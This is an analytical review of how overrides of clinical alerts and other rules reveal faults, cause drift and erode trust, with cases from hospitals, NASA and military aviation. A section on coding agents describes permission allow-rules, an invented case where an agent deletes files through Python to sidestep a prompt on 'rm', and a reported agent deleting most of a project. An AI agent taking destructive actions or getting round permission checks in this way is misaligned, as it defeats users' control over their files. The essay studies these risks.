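Their results are compatible with the evidence from Riyadh, because finding a fault takes much less information than estimating how common it is. One doctor who types that the patient's potassium is 4.3 can expose a defect that affects hundreds of alerts a week. But nobody can tell from that comment how many of the other overrides were appropriate, and people who bother to complain may not be typical users. A hospital can use comments to find faults and a random audit to estimate how common they are. Partners adopted a simple version of the first method. Its alert team receives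 a daily email of all the previous day's comments, with the angry ones highlighted.

### An alert that worked despite the overrides

An override can also hide that an alert changed what a doctor did. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial of an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert recommended a drug, a blood test and optional advice from a kidney specialist. The trial randomly assigned primary care doctors at 15 clinics either to see the alert or to work as usual while the software silently recorded when the alert would have appeared.

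The log made the alert look like a failure. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and put it off until the next visit another 14.6% of the time. Even when they accepted a recommended order, they often didn't sign it. The reasons they chose most often were that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient.

The doctors' comments suggest why so many waited. The alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the patient's chart, often before they had spoken, and blocked the screen until the doctor responded. One doctor wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Doctors also seem to have accepted the alert by mistake in four cases, each time prescribing a drug. The errors came to light when the patients got in touch.

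Despite the 742 overrides, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alert received an order that matched its advice, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors didn't see it. Blood pressure also fell more in the alert group. Samal and colleagues think that some doctors dismissed the alert and later followed its advice by placing the order themselves. Reviewers who audited only the overrides could have judged each one correctly and still missed this effect, because measuring it required a comparison group of doctors who never saw the alert.

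## How rules and practice drift when exceptions go unreviewed

Claims that unreviewed exceptions cause drift seldom rest on a comparison group like the one in the kidney alert trial. The usual evidence is a rule that went wrong while no one reviewed its overrides. Those overrides may have caused the problem, but they may also have been a symptom of it, or a warning that would have exposed it sooner if anyone had looked. Their role depends on whether conditions changed, exceptions widened or people stopped following the rule.

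### The end of masking at the Mayo Clinic

Al Wahsh and colleagues examined the pop-up alerts that staff overrode in the Mayo Clinic's hospitals from January to June 2023, excluding alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Of the clinic's about 1,500 different pop-ups, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

The team plotted the counts over time and looked for points where an alert's daily frequency at least doubled or halved. Eight of the 11 alerts were steady and three rose sharply. The override rate wouldn't have identified those three, because it averaged 95.3% for them and 95.0% for the steady ones. When nearly everyone dismisses an alert, its override rate barely changes even if the alert appears twice as often.

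Drift is a growing gap between rules and practice, so the steady alerts aren't evidence of it. A panel of more than thirty clinical and technical experts attributed four of the eight to regulatory requirements. One was a discharge planning reminder that nurses overrode 86% of the time, and it may have suited them poorly from the start.

One of the three rising alerts warned staff when a patient wasn't under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Its overrides jumped in April 2023 and came to almost 10% of the total. The expert panel didn't recognise the alert, so the team set up two smaller groups to investigate it. The technical group found no errors in its logic and no changes to it during those six months. The other group, which included clinicians from the hospital with the most overrides, found several likely causes:

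- Around the time of the jump, Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19 and began requiring them only around high-risk patients.
- The alert was originally a tool for infection control staff. Someone had later changed it to interrupt nurses and other clinicians, and the bedside nurses thought this kind of surveillance wasn't their job.
- High turnover meant that many of those nurses were new to the role.
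- The hospital had more complex patients and infection protocols than Mayo's other sites.

Here, reviewing the overrides sooner wouldn't have prevented the change in conditions that preceded them, but it might have revealed that the alert was already going to the wrong people. The change in masking policy can't be the only cause either, because it applied across the whole organisation, while one hospital produced most of the overrides. The evidence for each cause comes from timing and interviews, which is enough to suggest a repair but not to determine how much each contributed.

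Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to infection control staff, without a pop-up. They give no figures from after the change. They also found that Mayo required whoever requested a new alert to report on it within three months of launch, but did not make clear who on the clinical side was responsible for it afterwards. An alert could therefore pass that check and become outdated a year later.

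### Alerts that stopped appearing

A change can also stop an alert from firing. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes two such cases at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

The first alert concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid. It reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and hadn't had the test in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. Doctors still got reminders for patients already on the drug, whose records kept the old code, but not for patients who started it later.

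The alert applied only to patients who had been on the drug for a year, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. The number of alerts then fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug. One of the researchers discovered the fault in February 2013, when he tried to demonstrate the alert and it didn't appear.

The second alert reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead, since Massachusetts law requires regular testing of children. It failed for 850 days. Someone had added conditions about the patient's gender and smoking status, apparently by accident, and left both blank. The software treated blank conditions as false, so the alert could never appear. Staff were supposed to log such edits, but the log had no entry for this one, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find it.

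An override log can't reveal either fault. Suppose doctors override 60% of the thyroid reminders. If a third of the reminders disappear and doctors respond to the rest as before, the override rate stays at 60%. The number of overrides falls by a third, which looks like an improvement.

To estimate how many alerts were missing, the researchers fitted a trend to the daily counts from before and after each fault, allowing for quieter weekends. They used the trend to predict how many alerts should have appeared while the fault lasted:

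$$\text{missed alerts} = \text{expected alerts} - \text{actual alerts}$$

This gives 33,293 − 23,519 = 9,774 missed alerts for the thyroid alert and an estimated 176,708, or about 208 a day, for the lead alert. Far fewer patients were affected, because the software can repeat an alert for the same patient repeatedly.

A hospital could run the same calculation every week and investigate shortfalls as well as spikes. A slow decline like the thyroid alert's would be harder to catch, because a model that keeps adjusting to recent weeks would gradually lower its expected count too. To catch a slow decline, the hospital could compare the alert count with a number that doesn't depend on the alert, such as the number of patients taking amiodarone.

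The hospital had two other faults that made alerts appear too often, and users reported both almost immediately. After one software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders, including one to order a mammogram. The researchers also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only six from reports on alert performance. The survey was small and unrepresentative, but it suggests that many hospitals depend on users' complaints to find malfunctions, and users are much less likely to complain when an alert is missing.

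The later case series on medication routes, by Wright and colleagues, shows the same pattern. Comments from people who overrode alerts exposed three that appeared wrongly for patients using eye drops or drugs applied to the skin. Another organisation's alert suggested treatment for smokers who weren't taking an anti-smoking drug, such as varenicline. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The software counted the spray as an anti-smoking treatment, so the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it. One of the researchers found this silent fault by luck, after a Facebook advertisement for the spray prompted them to check.

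### From one approval to a rule that no longer binds

The widening of exceptions is much more closely linked to unreviewed overrides, because a standing exception is itself an override. The question is how a narrow exception becomes a broad one.

Developers approve nearly all permission prompts from coding agents, and many write permanent rules to avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

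Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and that another 43% allow any command run through an interpreter such as Python, which the company considers essentially equivalent. It doesn't make clear which users these percentages cover. If they cover all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had allowed almost any command. If they cover only users who wrote rules, just under half of those users had, or about 24% of all active users.

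An invented developer shows how this can happen:

1. The agent proposes to run a test script written in Python. The developer reads the command and allows it once.
2. Similar prompts appear twenty times that afternoon, so she writes a rule to stop them.
3. Her rule allows every command that starts with "python". Python can run any program, so the rule also covers a script that deletes a folder.
4. The prompts stop, and so do the records of her answers. A reviewer who looks for denied Python commands will find none.
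5. She finishes the work, but the rule stays in her settings.
6. Weeks later, the agent decides to delete some files. She has another rule that makes it ask before using `rm`, the usual delete command, but it deletes them through Python instead and no prompt appears.

The rule about deletion no longer protects her files, though it is still in her settings. She approved one script and then tried to reduce interruptions, but she never decided to let the agent delete things without asking.

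Sometimes the software itself offers the broader rule. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a Codex prompt about replacing a word in one file. The prompt included a permanent option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit many other files.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. This exception, made for one job, was still in force when the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

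Automatic approval was a contributing factor in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. That doesn't show it raised the risk, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. If that was typical of other agents, automatic approval would appear in roughly a quarter of the reports even if it made no difference. The comparison is crude because the reports cover 13 products and a longer period than Anthropic's figure does.

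Permanent allow-rules can accumulate even if developers' behaviour stays the same, so their growth doesn't prove that developers are becoming careless. If 2% of the users without a rule wrote one each week, and nobody deleted any, the share of users with a rule would rise from 49.5% by about five points in five weeks, as Anthropic observed. Figures on how many rules users narrow or delete would show whether anyone is reviewing them.

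While Claude Code's auto mode is on, it ignores the broadest allow-rules so that its automated check can examine the commands they would have allowed. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode, even if the user hasn't looked at them in the meantime.

An exception can also be too broad from the start. In their series on medication routes, Wright and colleagues describe an organisation whose software didn't warn about duplicate drugs if the patient took them by different routes. This exception made sense for someone who used an antifungal shampoo and took the same drug by mouth, but it also turned off the warning for patients on both an injected and an oral blood thinner, which was likely to be inappropriate.

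### The Challenger waivers

Practice can also move away from a rule when neither the rule nor its conditions have changed. The best-known account comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of its booster rockets.

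According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When tests and flights showed damage, they increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In July 1985, after a flight on which a main seal had failed and its backup had eroded, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches. The commission found that the manager of the booster project then regularly waived the constraint. These waivers were overrides that together worked much like a standing exception.

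Vaughan, in *System Effects*, argues that the engineers and managers didn't think they were gambling. She calls the process *normalisation of deviance*, in which people repeatedly accept a departure from what they expected until it seems normal. A flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur, while others happened so often that they seemed part of how the shuttle worked. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the damage was tolerable.

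Safe returns were weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every flight had had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe returns would still have been

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{25}\right)^{24} \approx 0.38$$

The standard can also shift a lot through small changes. Suppose each review accepts up to 10% more damage than the previous review's limit. After ten reviews, the limit is about 2.6 times the original. Reviewers would see the whole increase if they compared the damage with the original design instead.

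NASA reviewed the exceptions that preceded the Challenger disaster, although the case is often cited as a warning about unchecked ones. Its four-level Flight Readiness Review was open to everyone and deliberately adversarial. Vaughan found that senior officials ratified the decisions to keep flying in this review because they depended on the project teams for their information. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that the supposed rule violations she studied, including formal waivers, had followed NASA's rules completely. The case is therefore better evidence that reviewers can approve drift than that a lack of review causes it.

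After the accident, NASA began recording all anomalies and tracking trends, and let engineers take part at every level of the review. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, because a piece of insulating foam had struck it during launch. Foam had been coming loose for years, and NASA had come to accept that too. Vaughan, who worked for the board that investigated the second accident, points out that NASA hadn't made its safety offices independent, as the first commission had demanded, and that they still got their money from the programmes they oversaw. Better records weren't enough to prevent the second accident, but we can't tell from Columbia whether they would have been enough with independent reviewers.

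The main criticism of Vaughan's account is that it lets managers off too lightly. She says everyone at NASA knew about the problem and nobody hid it. But the Presidential Commission found that NASA engineers had objected to the joint in writing in 1978 and 1979, and that one memo called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The first erosion in flight, in November 1981, didn't come up at the next top-level readiness review. These facts suggest that some people never accepted the risk and others failed to pass on what they knew. But the engineers wrote these memos before the first shuttle flight, so later safe returns may still have changed people's minds.

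Hindsight also limits Vaughan's analysis. She reports that many of the shuttle's parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so NASA must have accepted many anomalies that never led to disaster. A study of two accidents can't show how often accepting an anomaly does.

### Practical drift

In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, called the underlying problem *practical drift*, the slow separation of everyday local practice from written procedure.

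Planners write detailed rules because units may one day depend on each other closely. On most days the units barely interact, so each adapts the rules to its own work. The adaptation saves time, nothing bad happens, and newcomers learn it as the normal way to do the job. This becomes dangerous when the units suddenly have to rely on each other, because each assumes the others still follow the written rules. In Iraq, the fighter pilots expected to be the first aircraft in the area that day, but the helicopters were already there.

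At NASA, waivers went up through formal reviews, but the adaptations Snook describes stay inside one unit, where outsiders have little chance to question them. His account therefore better supports the idea that a lack of review lets drift continue, though one accident can't show that a review would have stopped the drift.

The main objection to the theory of practical drift is that it assumes the written rule once worked and people once followed it. Some procedures never fit the job, and people adapt them from the start because they couldn't do the work otherwise. Forcing everyone to follow such a rule could make things worse. The theory also gives little help in telling dangerous adaptations from useful ones before something goes wrong.

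### Overrides of hospital medicine cabinets

Both the theory and the objection apply to automated dispensing cabinets, which are common in hospitals. These computer-controlled cupboards store medicines on the ward and record who takes what. In many hospitals, a nurse can normally take a drug only after a pharmacist has checked the prescription. An override, meant for emergencies, lets the nurse take it before the check.

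In *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 54 publications on these cabinets. One, a 2023 American article, warns that frequent overrides outside emergencies contribute to medication errors. This is plausible because those overrides remove a safety check, but it doesn't show that overrides are becoming more common or that a lack of review is the cause.

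A hospital that tracks only the total number of overrides could easily miss drift. Suppose nurses on a ward use overrides to take drugs 600 times in January, 150 of them in emergencies, and 600 times in June, only 60 of them in emergencies. The total hasn't changed, but the share outside emergencies has risen from 75% to 90%. The hospital would notice only if someone checked why nurses took the drugs.

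The nurses may also have a good reason to override. If a patient is in pain and the pharmacist's check takes two hours, the override makes up for a slow pharmacy. A hospital could test this by speeding up the checks on some wards, chosen at random. If non-emergency overrides fell on those wards, the delay was probably causing many of them. If they didn't, habit would become a more likely explanation.

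A 2007 Canadian study in the same review supports the objection to Snook. It found that cabinets achieved only part of their potential because the project neglected the context in which nurses worked. The hospital introduced the cabinets during a staff shortage, and existing practices such as splitting doses needed more attention. Some of what looks like drift from the cabinet's rules could therefore be a mismatch between the rules and the nurses' work that existed from the start.

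### How to test whether missing reviews cause drift

A hospital that reviews overrides can't tell whether review prevents drift by comparing itself with one that doesn't, because the two probably also differ in staff and software. Drift can also cause a lack of review, because a rule that has drifted may produce so many overrides that nobody has time to read them.

A better study would randomly assign half of a hospital's alerts to a quarterly review and leave the others as they were, with their overrides recorded but unread. If leaving them unread for the whole study seemed unsafe, the hospital could start the reviews at different, randomly chosen dates and compare the alerts still waiting with those already under review. Either version would need several things:

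- A measure of drift that doesn't depend on overrides. Experts who don't know which alerts had reviews would compare each one with current guidelines and patients' charts, including charts where the alert should have appeared but didn't.
- A measurement at the start, because an alert that was always bad hasn't drifted.
- Enough time. The thyroid alert's fault had no visible effect for a year, so a six-month study would have missed it.
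- Reviewers who can change the alert and who don't get all their evidence from the people who requested it.
- Enough alerts. If 20% of unreviewed alerts became outdated within two years and reviews cut this to 10%, the study would need about 200 alerts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Mayo Clinic has that many pop-ups, but Nationwide Children's Hospital, with nearly 170, doesn't.

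To study how people's habits change, researchers would have to assign whole wards, not individual alerts, to be with or without review, which would probably take several hospitals. A nurse who gets used to dismissing one alert may start dismissing others, so reviewing half the alerts on a ward could affect how nurses respond to the other half.

A company that makes coding agents could run a similar test much faster. It could ask a random half of its users to confirm or narrow their broad allow-rules every month, leave the other half alone, and count how often the agents in each group ran commands unrelated to the task the user wrote the rule for.

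## Whether unreviewed overrides erode users' trust

A common explanation for why people get used to dismissing a warning is that they no longer trust it, because it keeps making the same mistake and nobody fixes it. Override records alone can't confirm this, since they show what people did but not what they thought of the rule.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or machine, will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Reliance* is what the person then does, which may not match their trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because starting it takes too long. A doctor may distrust an alert but follow it because she has no time to check the chart.

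In Carnation, Washington, an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. A resident told Nautilus, a science magazine, that she no longer trusts the siren, and that if it had gone off that day she would have waited to find out whether the alarm was real. Her answer is good evidence that she distrusts the siren, but weaker evidence of what she would do in an emergency.

Lee and See argue that users' trust should match what the system can do, and they call this match *calibration*. They give an example of overtrust, or too much trust, in which pilots who trusted an autopilot didn't take control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also give an example of distrust, or too little trust, in which operators at some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

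A fall in trust isn't always a problem by this standard. If an alert is wrong 99 times in 100, a doctor is right to stop trusting it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant said that staff didn't rely on their ineffective alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there". It becomes a problem if the hospital fixes the alert so that it is right 40 times in 100, and the doctor still dismisses it unread.

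### From a wrong warning to a missed one

The claim that unreviewed overrides erode trust usually runs like this:

1. A rule gives a wrong warning.
2. The user overrides it.
3. Nobody reviews the override, so the same wrong warning keeps appearing.
4. The user stops reading the warning.
5. A correct warning appears, and the user dismisses that too.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* states as background that false alarms make overriding a habit, and that clinicians then overlook true warnings. This loss of attention is usually called *alert fatigue*.

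Hospital records support the early steps. A blood-thinner alert at Leuven, for example, kept producing the same false alarms while pharmacists dealt with overrides one at a time. It is less clear whether users stop reading alerts and, if they do, whether the lack of review is the reason.

### Experiments with false alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, a pattern called *probability matching*. The rest used an all-or-none strategy.

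Probability matching works badly when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and someone answers 25 at random, they will miss about 19 true alarms and make about 19 needless responses. Suppose that a needless response does one unit of harm and a missed alarm does nine. Matching then does about 188 units of harm, compared with 75 for answering every alarm and 225 for ignoring them all.

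Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants in total. When alarms were right half the time or less and participants couldn't check them, most participants left many unanswered. When they could compare an alarm with other data, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. The demands of other tasks affected this result. A hospital could therefore show the potassium reading and its date in the alert, so that a busy doctor can check the warning quickly.

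The Seoul doctors whose responses Park and colleagues audited seem to have done some checking of this kind. They were far more likely to follow a relevant alert than an irrelevant one, so they weren't choosing at random, even though the share of alerts they followed almost equalled the share that were relevant, which looks like probability matching.

#### What false alarms cost people who check

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report on an experiment published the next year, examines both *compliance*, which is what people do when an alarm sounds, and *reliance*, which is what they do when it is silent. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly. Someone who relies on a smoke detector in the narrower sense doesn't keep walking to the kitchen to check for fire.

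Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, so only 56% of its alarms were true. These students still responded to 93% of the true alarms, compared with 96% in a group whose alarm was always right. They also responded to 35% of the false ones.

The false alarms did more harm to performance on the joystick task. In the seconds before any failure or alarm, the group's average tracking error was 243, compared with 98 in the group with a perfect alarm and 131 in the group with no alarm. The students were apparently watching the gauge even while the alarm was silent, although this alarm never missed a failure. Most of the harm would not have shown up in a log of their responses to true alarms. But the groups had only about eight students each, and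 the researchers had told them what kind of errors to expect. People who discover an alarm's faults on their own may react differently.

#### False alarms that make sense

The reason for a false alarm matters too. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) tested collision warnings on 64 people in a driving simulator. Two groups each got 17 warnings, only 5 of which came before an event that called for action. The remaining 12 were random for one group, while for the other they came with visible events that turned out to be harmless, such as a vehicle parking.

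In the driving simulator, both warning systems were right 29% of the time. Random warnings reduced drivers' trust and compliance, while understandable ones fostered both during later events. Precision alone can't explain this difference. The result suggests that an organisation might protect trust by telling users why a warning appeared, even before it can make the warnings more accurate. False warnings were far more frequent in the simulator than in real driving, so the size of the effect on the road could be quite different.

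### Repeated reminders in clinics

Clinicians get warnings for years, much longer than the hour an experiment may last. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City over three and a half years. The data covered about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to vaccinate a patient, and 326,000 drug alerts.

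The researchers compared two explanations for alert fatigue. Under *cognitive overload*, people get too many warnings to pick out the useful ones. Under *desensitisation*, they respond less to a particular warning the more often they see it. The two problems need different remedies. A hospital could reduce overload by removing useless warnings, but it might have to redesign or replace a useful warning that people had got used to.

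The evidence fitted overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

When a clinician dismisses a reminder and it returns at the patient's next visit, the situation is close to one in which overrides change nothing. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its later appearances for that patient, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it the first time. This could be habit, but the original reason may also still apply, as it would if a patient who refused a vaccine in March refused it again in June.

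The study also can't show that repeats caused clinicians to accept fewer reminders. The researchers compared clinicians' averages, and those who got more reminders may have had patients for whom the advice was less suitable. A randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues, which Ancker and colleagues cite, gives stronger evidence that volume affects attention. Recipients got public health messages by email, fax or text, and each extra message a week cut their odds of remembering the content by 41%. If half would otherwise have remembered a message, one more a week would reduce that to about 37%.

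#### Whether responses fall over time

If users gradually give up on a rule, acceptance should fall in the months after launch. Ancker and colleagues could test this for only six new reminders. Acceptance of one peaked early and then declined, but it was a flu vaccination reminder, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

Other studies do show a decline. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, describes two large American medical centres where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Falling trust could explain the rise, but so could a change in the alerts or the patients.

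Improvements in override rates are just as hard to interpret. At a children's hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. The fall could reflect recovered trust, but, as at Jurong, removing alerts that people always override lowers the rate even if nobody behaves differently. Removing 50 such alerts from every 100 would account for the whole fall.

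### A hospital study that found no sign of fatigue

Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, found no evidence of alert fatigue in a large teaching hospital system. Over four days, 461 physicians overrode 93% of 2,455 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The number of alerts a physician received didn't predict how often that physician overrode them, and accounted for about 3% of the variation in override rates (R² = 0.03, p = 0.41).

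Bryant and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue didn't seem to contribute to the overrides, and that hospitals should question the basic premises of these alerts. An earlier systematic review that Ancker and colleagues cite also found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the percentage overridden.

The four-day comparison is a weak test because physicians saw an average of only 1.3 alerts a day. If they had formed a habit over several years, a count from one week would provide little evidence of it. The override rate was also already 93%, so fatigue could not have raised it much further.

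Another possible limitation is that the analysis used few data points. In an ordinary correlation across 461 physicians, the reported R² of 0.03 would give a p-value well below 0.001. The reported p-value of 0.41 would fit about 25 data points, so the researchers may have compared groups of physicians or a small subset.

Another of their results is harder to explain by fatigue. Senior physicians and physicians in training had similar override rates, although the seniors had probably seen many more alerts over their careers. Either people form the habit of overriding very quickly, or most of them are reacting to poor alerts from the start.

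### Whether users then miss correct warnings

Users sometimes dismiss correct and important warnings. Of the 158 overrides that Slight and colleagues judged inappropriate, 34 put patients at higher risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 at higher risk of heart damage. These were risks rather than recorded injuries, and Slight and colleagues didn't test whether earlier false alarms had led to the overrides.

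A review of warfarin alerts that Ancker and colleagues cite found only one factor associated with inappropriate overrides, the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. This supports the idea that poor warnings lead users to disregard good ones, but it could reflect distraction in the moment as much as trust lost over months.

Research on patient monitors reports similar problems. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that, of 48 studies that examined alerting, 30 found mostly negative effects and 14 found positive effects. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some disabled alarms because of earlier fatigue.

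### Leaving an algorithm after seeing it err

People may also abandon a rule after only a few mistakes. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts before choosing between it and a human forecaster. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*.

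The same researchers reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This complicates the claim that unreviewed overrides erode trust. An override button gives users some control over the result, so it might keep them using a flawed rule even if nobody reads the log. But the participants didn't spend months correcting the same error, and they might have lost patience if they had.

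People may react similarly to errors by AI agents. In the data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues, fewer participants gave automatic permission to agents that had made mistakes. Withholding automatic permission is an overreaction if the mistakes are rare and trivial, but it is sensible if the agent tried to share a passport number with the wrong company.

### Telling users what their overrides changed

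Most of this evidence concerns wrong warnings rather than a lack of review. In the alarm experiments, the groups differed in how the alarms erred, and nobody reviewed the alarms in any group. If a committee reviewed an alert every month but left it unchanged, doctors would get the same false alarms as they would at a hospital with no committee.

Review could protect trust by improving the rule, or by showing users that somebody listens to them. The Dietvorst experiments come closest to testing the second possibility, but they gave people control over a forecast and didn't report back on earlier corrections. None of the studies described here compared users who were told what their overrides had changed with users who heard nothing, so we can't tell from them whether such a message affects later trust or reliance.

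There is good reason to expect that a message telling doctors an alert has improved would have some effect, because a doctor who dismisses the alert without reading it can't notice the improvement. The message might be the only way she finds out. It could also do harm if it leads her to believe that the hospital has fixed more than it has.

A hospital could find out by repairing an alert and randomly assigning its wards to three groups:

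- Some wards keep the old alert for the length of the study.
- Some get the repaired alert without any announcement.
- Some get the repaired alert and a note that says which overrides led to the change and which patients the alert now covers.

Comparing the wards with and without the note would show what the note adds to the repair. The hospital should count how many correct warnings doctors follow and how many false ones they dismiss, because a note that made doctors accept every warning would replace distrust with overtrust. A short survey could measure trust separately.

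The study would also have to follow doctors over time, which trials often fail to do. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people. Only 51 took account of how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi propose splitting an algorithm's total effect at time *t* into two parts:

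$$\tau_t = \delta_t + \Delta_t$$

Here τ is the difference between people who have had the algorithm all along and people who have never had it. The immediate effect, δ, is the algorithm's effect on someone who first gets it at time *t*. The habituation effect, Δ, is the difference that earlier exposure makes. Suppose an alert, six months into a trial, prevents 10 errors per 100 patients among doctors who have just received it, but only 4 among doctors who have had it from the start. The habituation effect is then −6. Researchers can estimate it by giving the alert to randomly chosen doctors on different dates. If the habituation effect were closer to zero on wards that got the notes, the notes would probably be helping doctors keep paying attention.

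### When a rule is rarely wrong

Users can also trust a rule too much because it rarely fails. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the automatic navigation system malfunctioned and the crew didn't step in. Lee and See report that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance as a recognised source of bad outcomes with decision support. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands Anthropic planted may have had a similar problem.

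A more accurate rule can even let more errors through. Suppose a rule makes an error in a share *e* of cases, people check a share *k* of its outputs, and checking always catches an error. The share of cases in which an error gets through is

$$e\,(1-k)$$

If the rule is wrong in 10% of cases and people check 90% of its outputs, errors get through in 1% of cases. If the organisation improves the rule until it is wrong in only 2% of cases, and people respond by checking just 20% of its outputs, errors get through in 1.6% of cases. People would have to check more than half of the outputs to let fewer errors through than before.

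A decline in checking would look like progress in the override log. If people override every error they catch and nothing else, the override rate falls from 9% to 0.4%. Part of that fall comes from the better rule and part from people who have stopped checking. To separate the two, the organisation would have to audit a random sample of the outputs that people accepted.

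## Whether automatic learning corrects a rule or entrenches its errors

When people accept a rule's outputs without checking them, software that learns from their responses counts those acceptances as approval. It can also stop giving a correct but difficult recommendation because most users override it, which Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*.

In one example, 50 primary care clinicians are advised to start heart-failure patients on an SGLT2 inhibitor. The advice is right, but 35 of the clinicians don't trust their skill with the drug, so they override the advice and refer the patients to a cardiologist. The other 15 accept it. A system that counts every response equally would rank referral above the drug, by 35 to 15, and stop recommending the drug. The 35 clinicians who most needed help with the drug would then no longer get even a reminder to use it.

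### Weighting clinicians by capability

Singh and colleagues' remedy is to give each clinician a capability score κ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine, and to give more weight to the responses of more capable clinicians. In a simplified tally, each response counts as

$$\text{weight} = b + \kappa$$

where *b* is a base weight that everyone gets. Singh and colleagues put the capability of the 35 at about 0.2. Suppose the 15 who accept have a capability of 0.9.

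| Base weight | 15 acceptances | 35 overrides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 × 1.0 = 15 | 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 | The system keeps recommending the drug |
| 0.5 | 15 × 1.4 = 21 | 35 × 0.7 = 24.5 | The system drops it |

The result reverses at a base weight of about 0.33. Singh and colleagues include a base weight because even less capable clinicians provide some information, but they don't say how large it should be. Small errors in the capability scores can also reverse the result. With a base weight of 0.1, the drug loses if the 35 have a capability of 0.35 instead of 0.2.

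The full method's result is harder to reverse than this tally's. The method uses the weight twice, once in the preference formula and again when it adds up the evidence, which in effect squares the weights. If referral is the default action, the drug then wins at both base weights in the table and loses only when the base weight is above about 1.13. Someone still has to choose the base weight, and the clinicians' responses alone can't show which choice is right.

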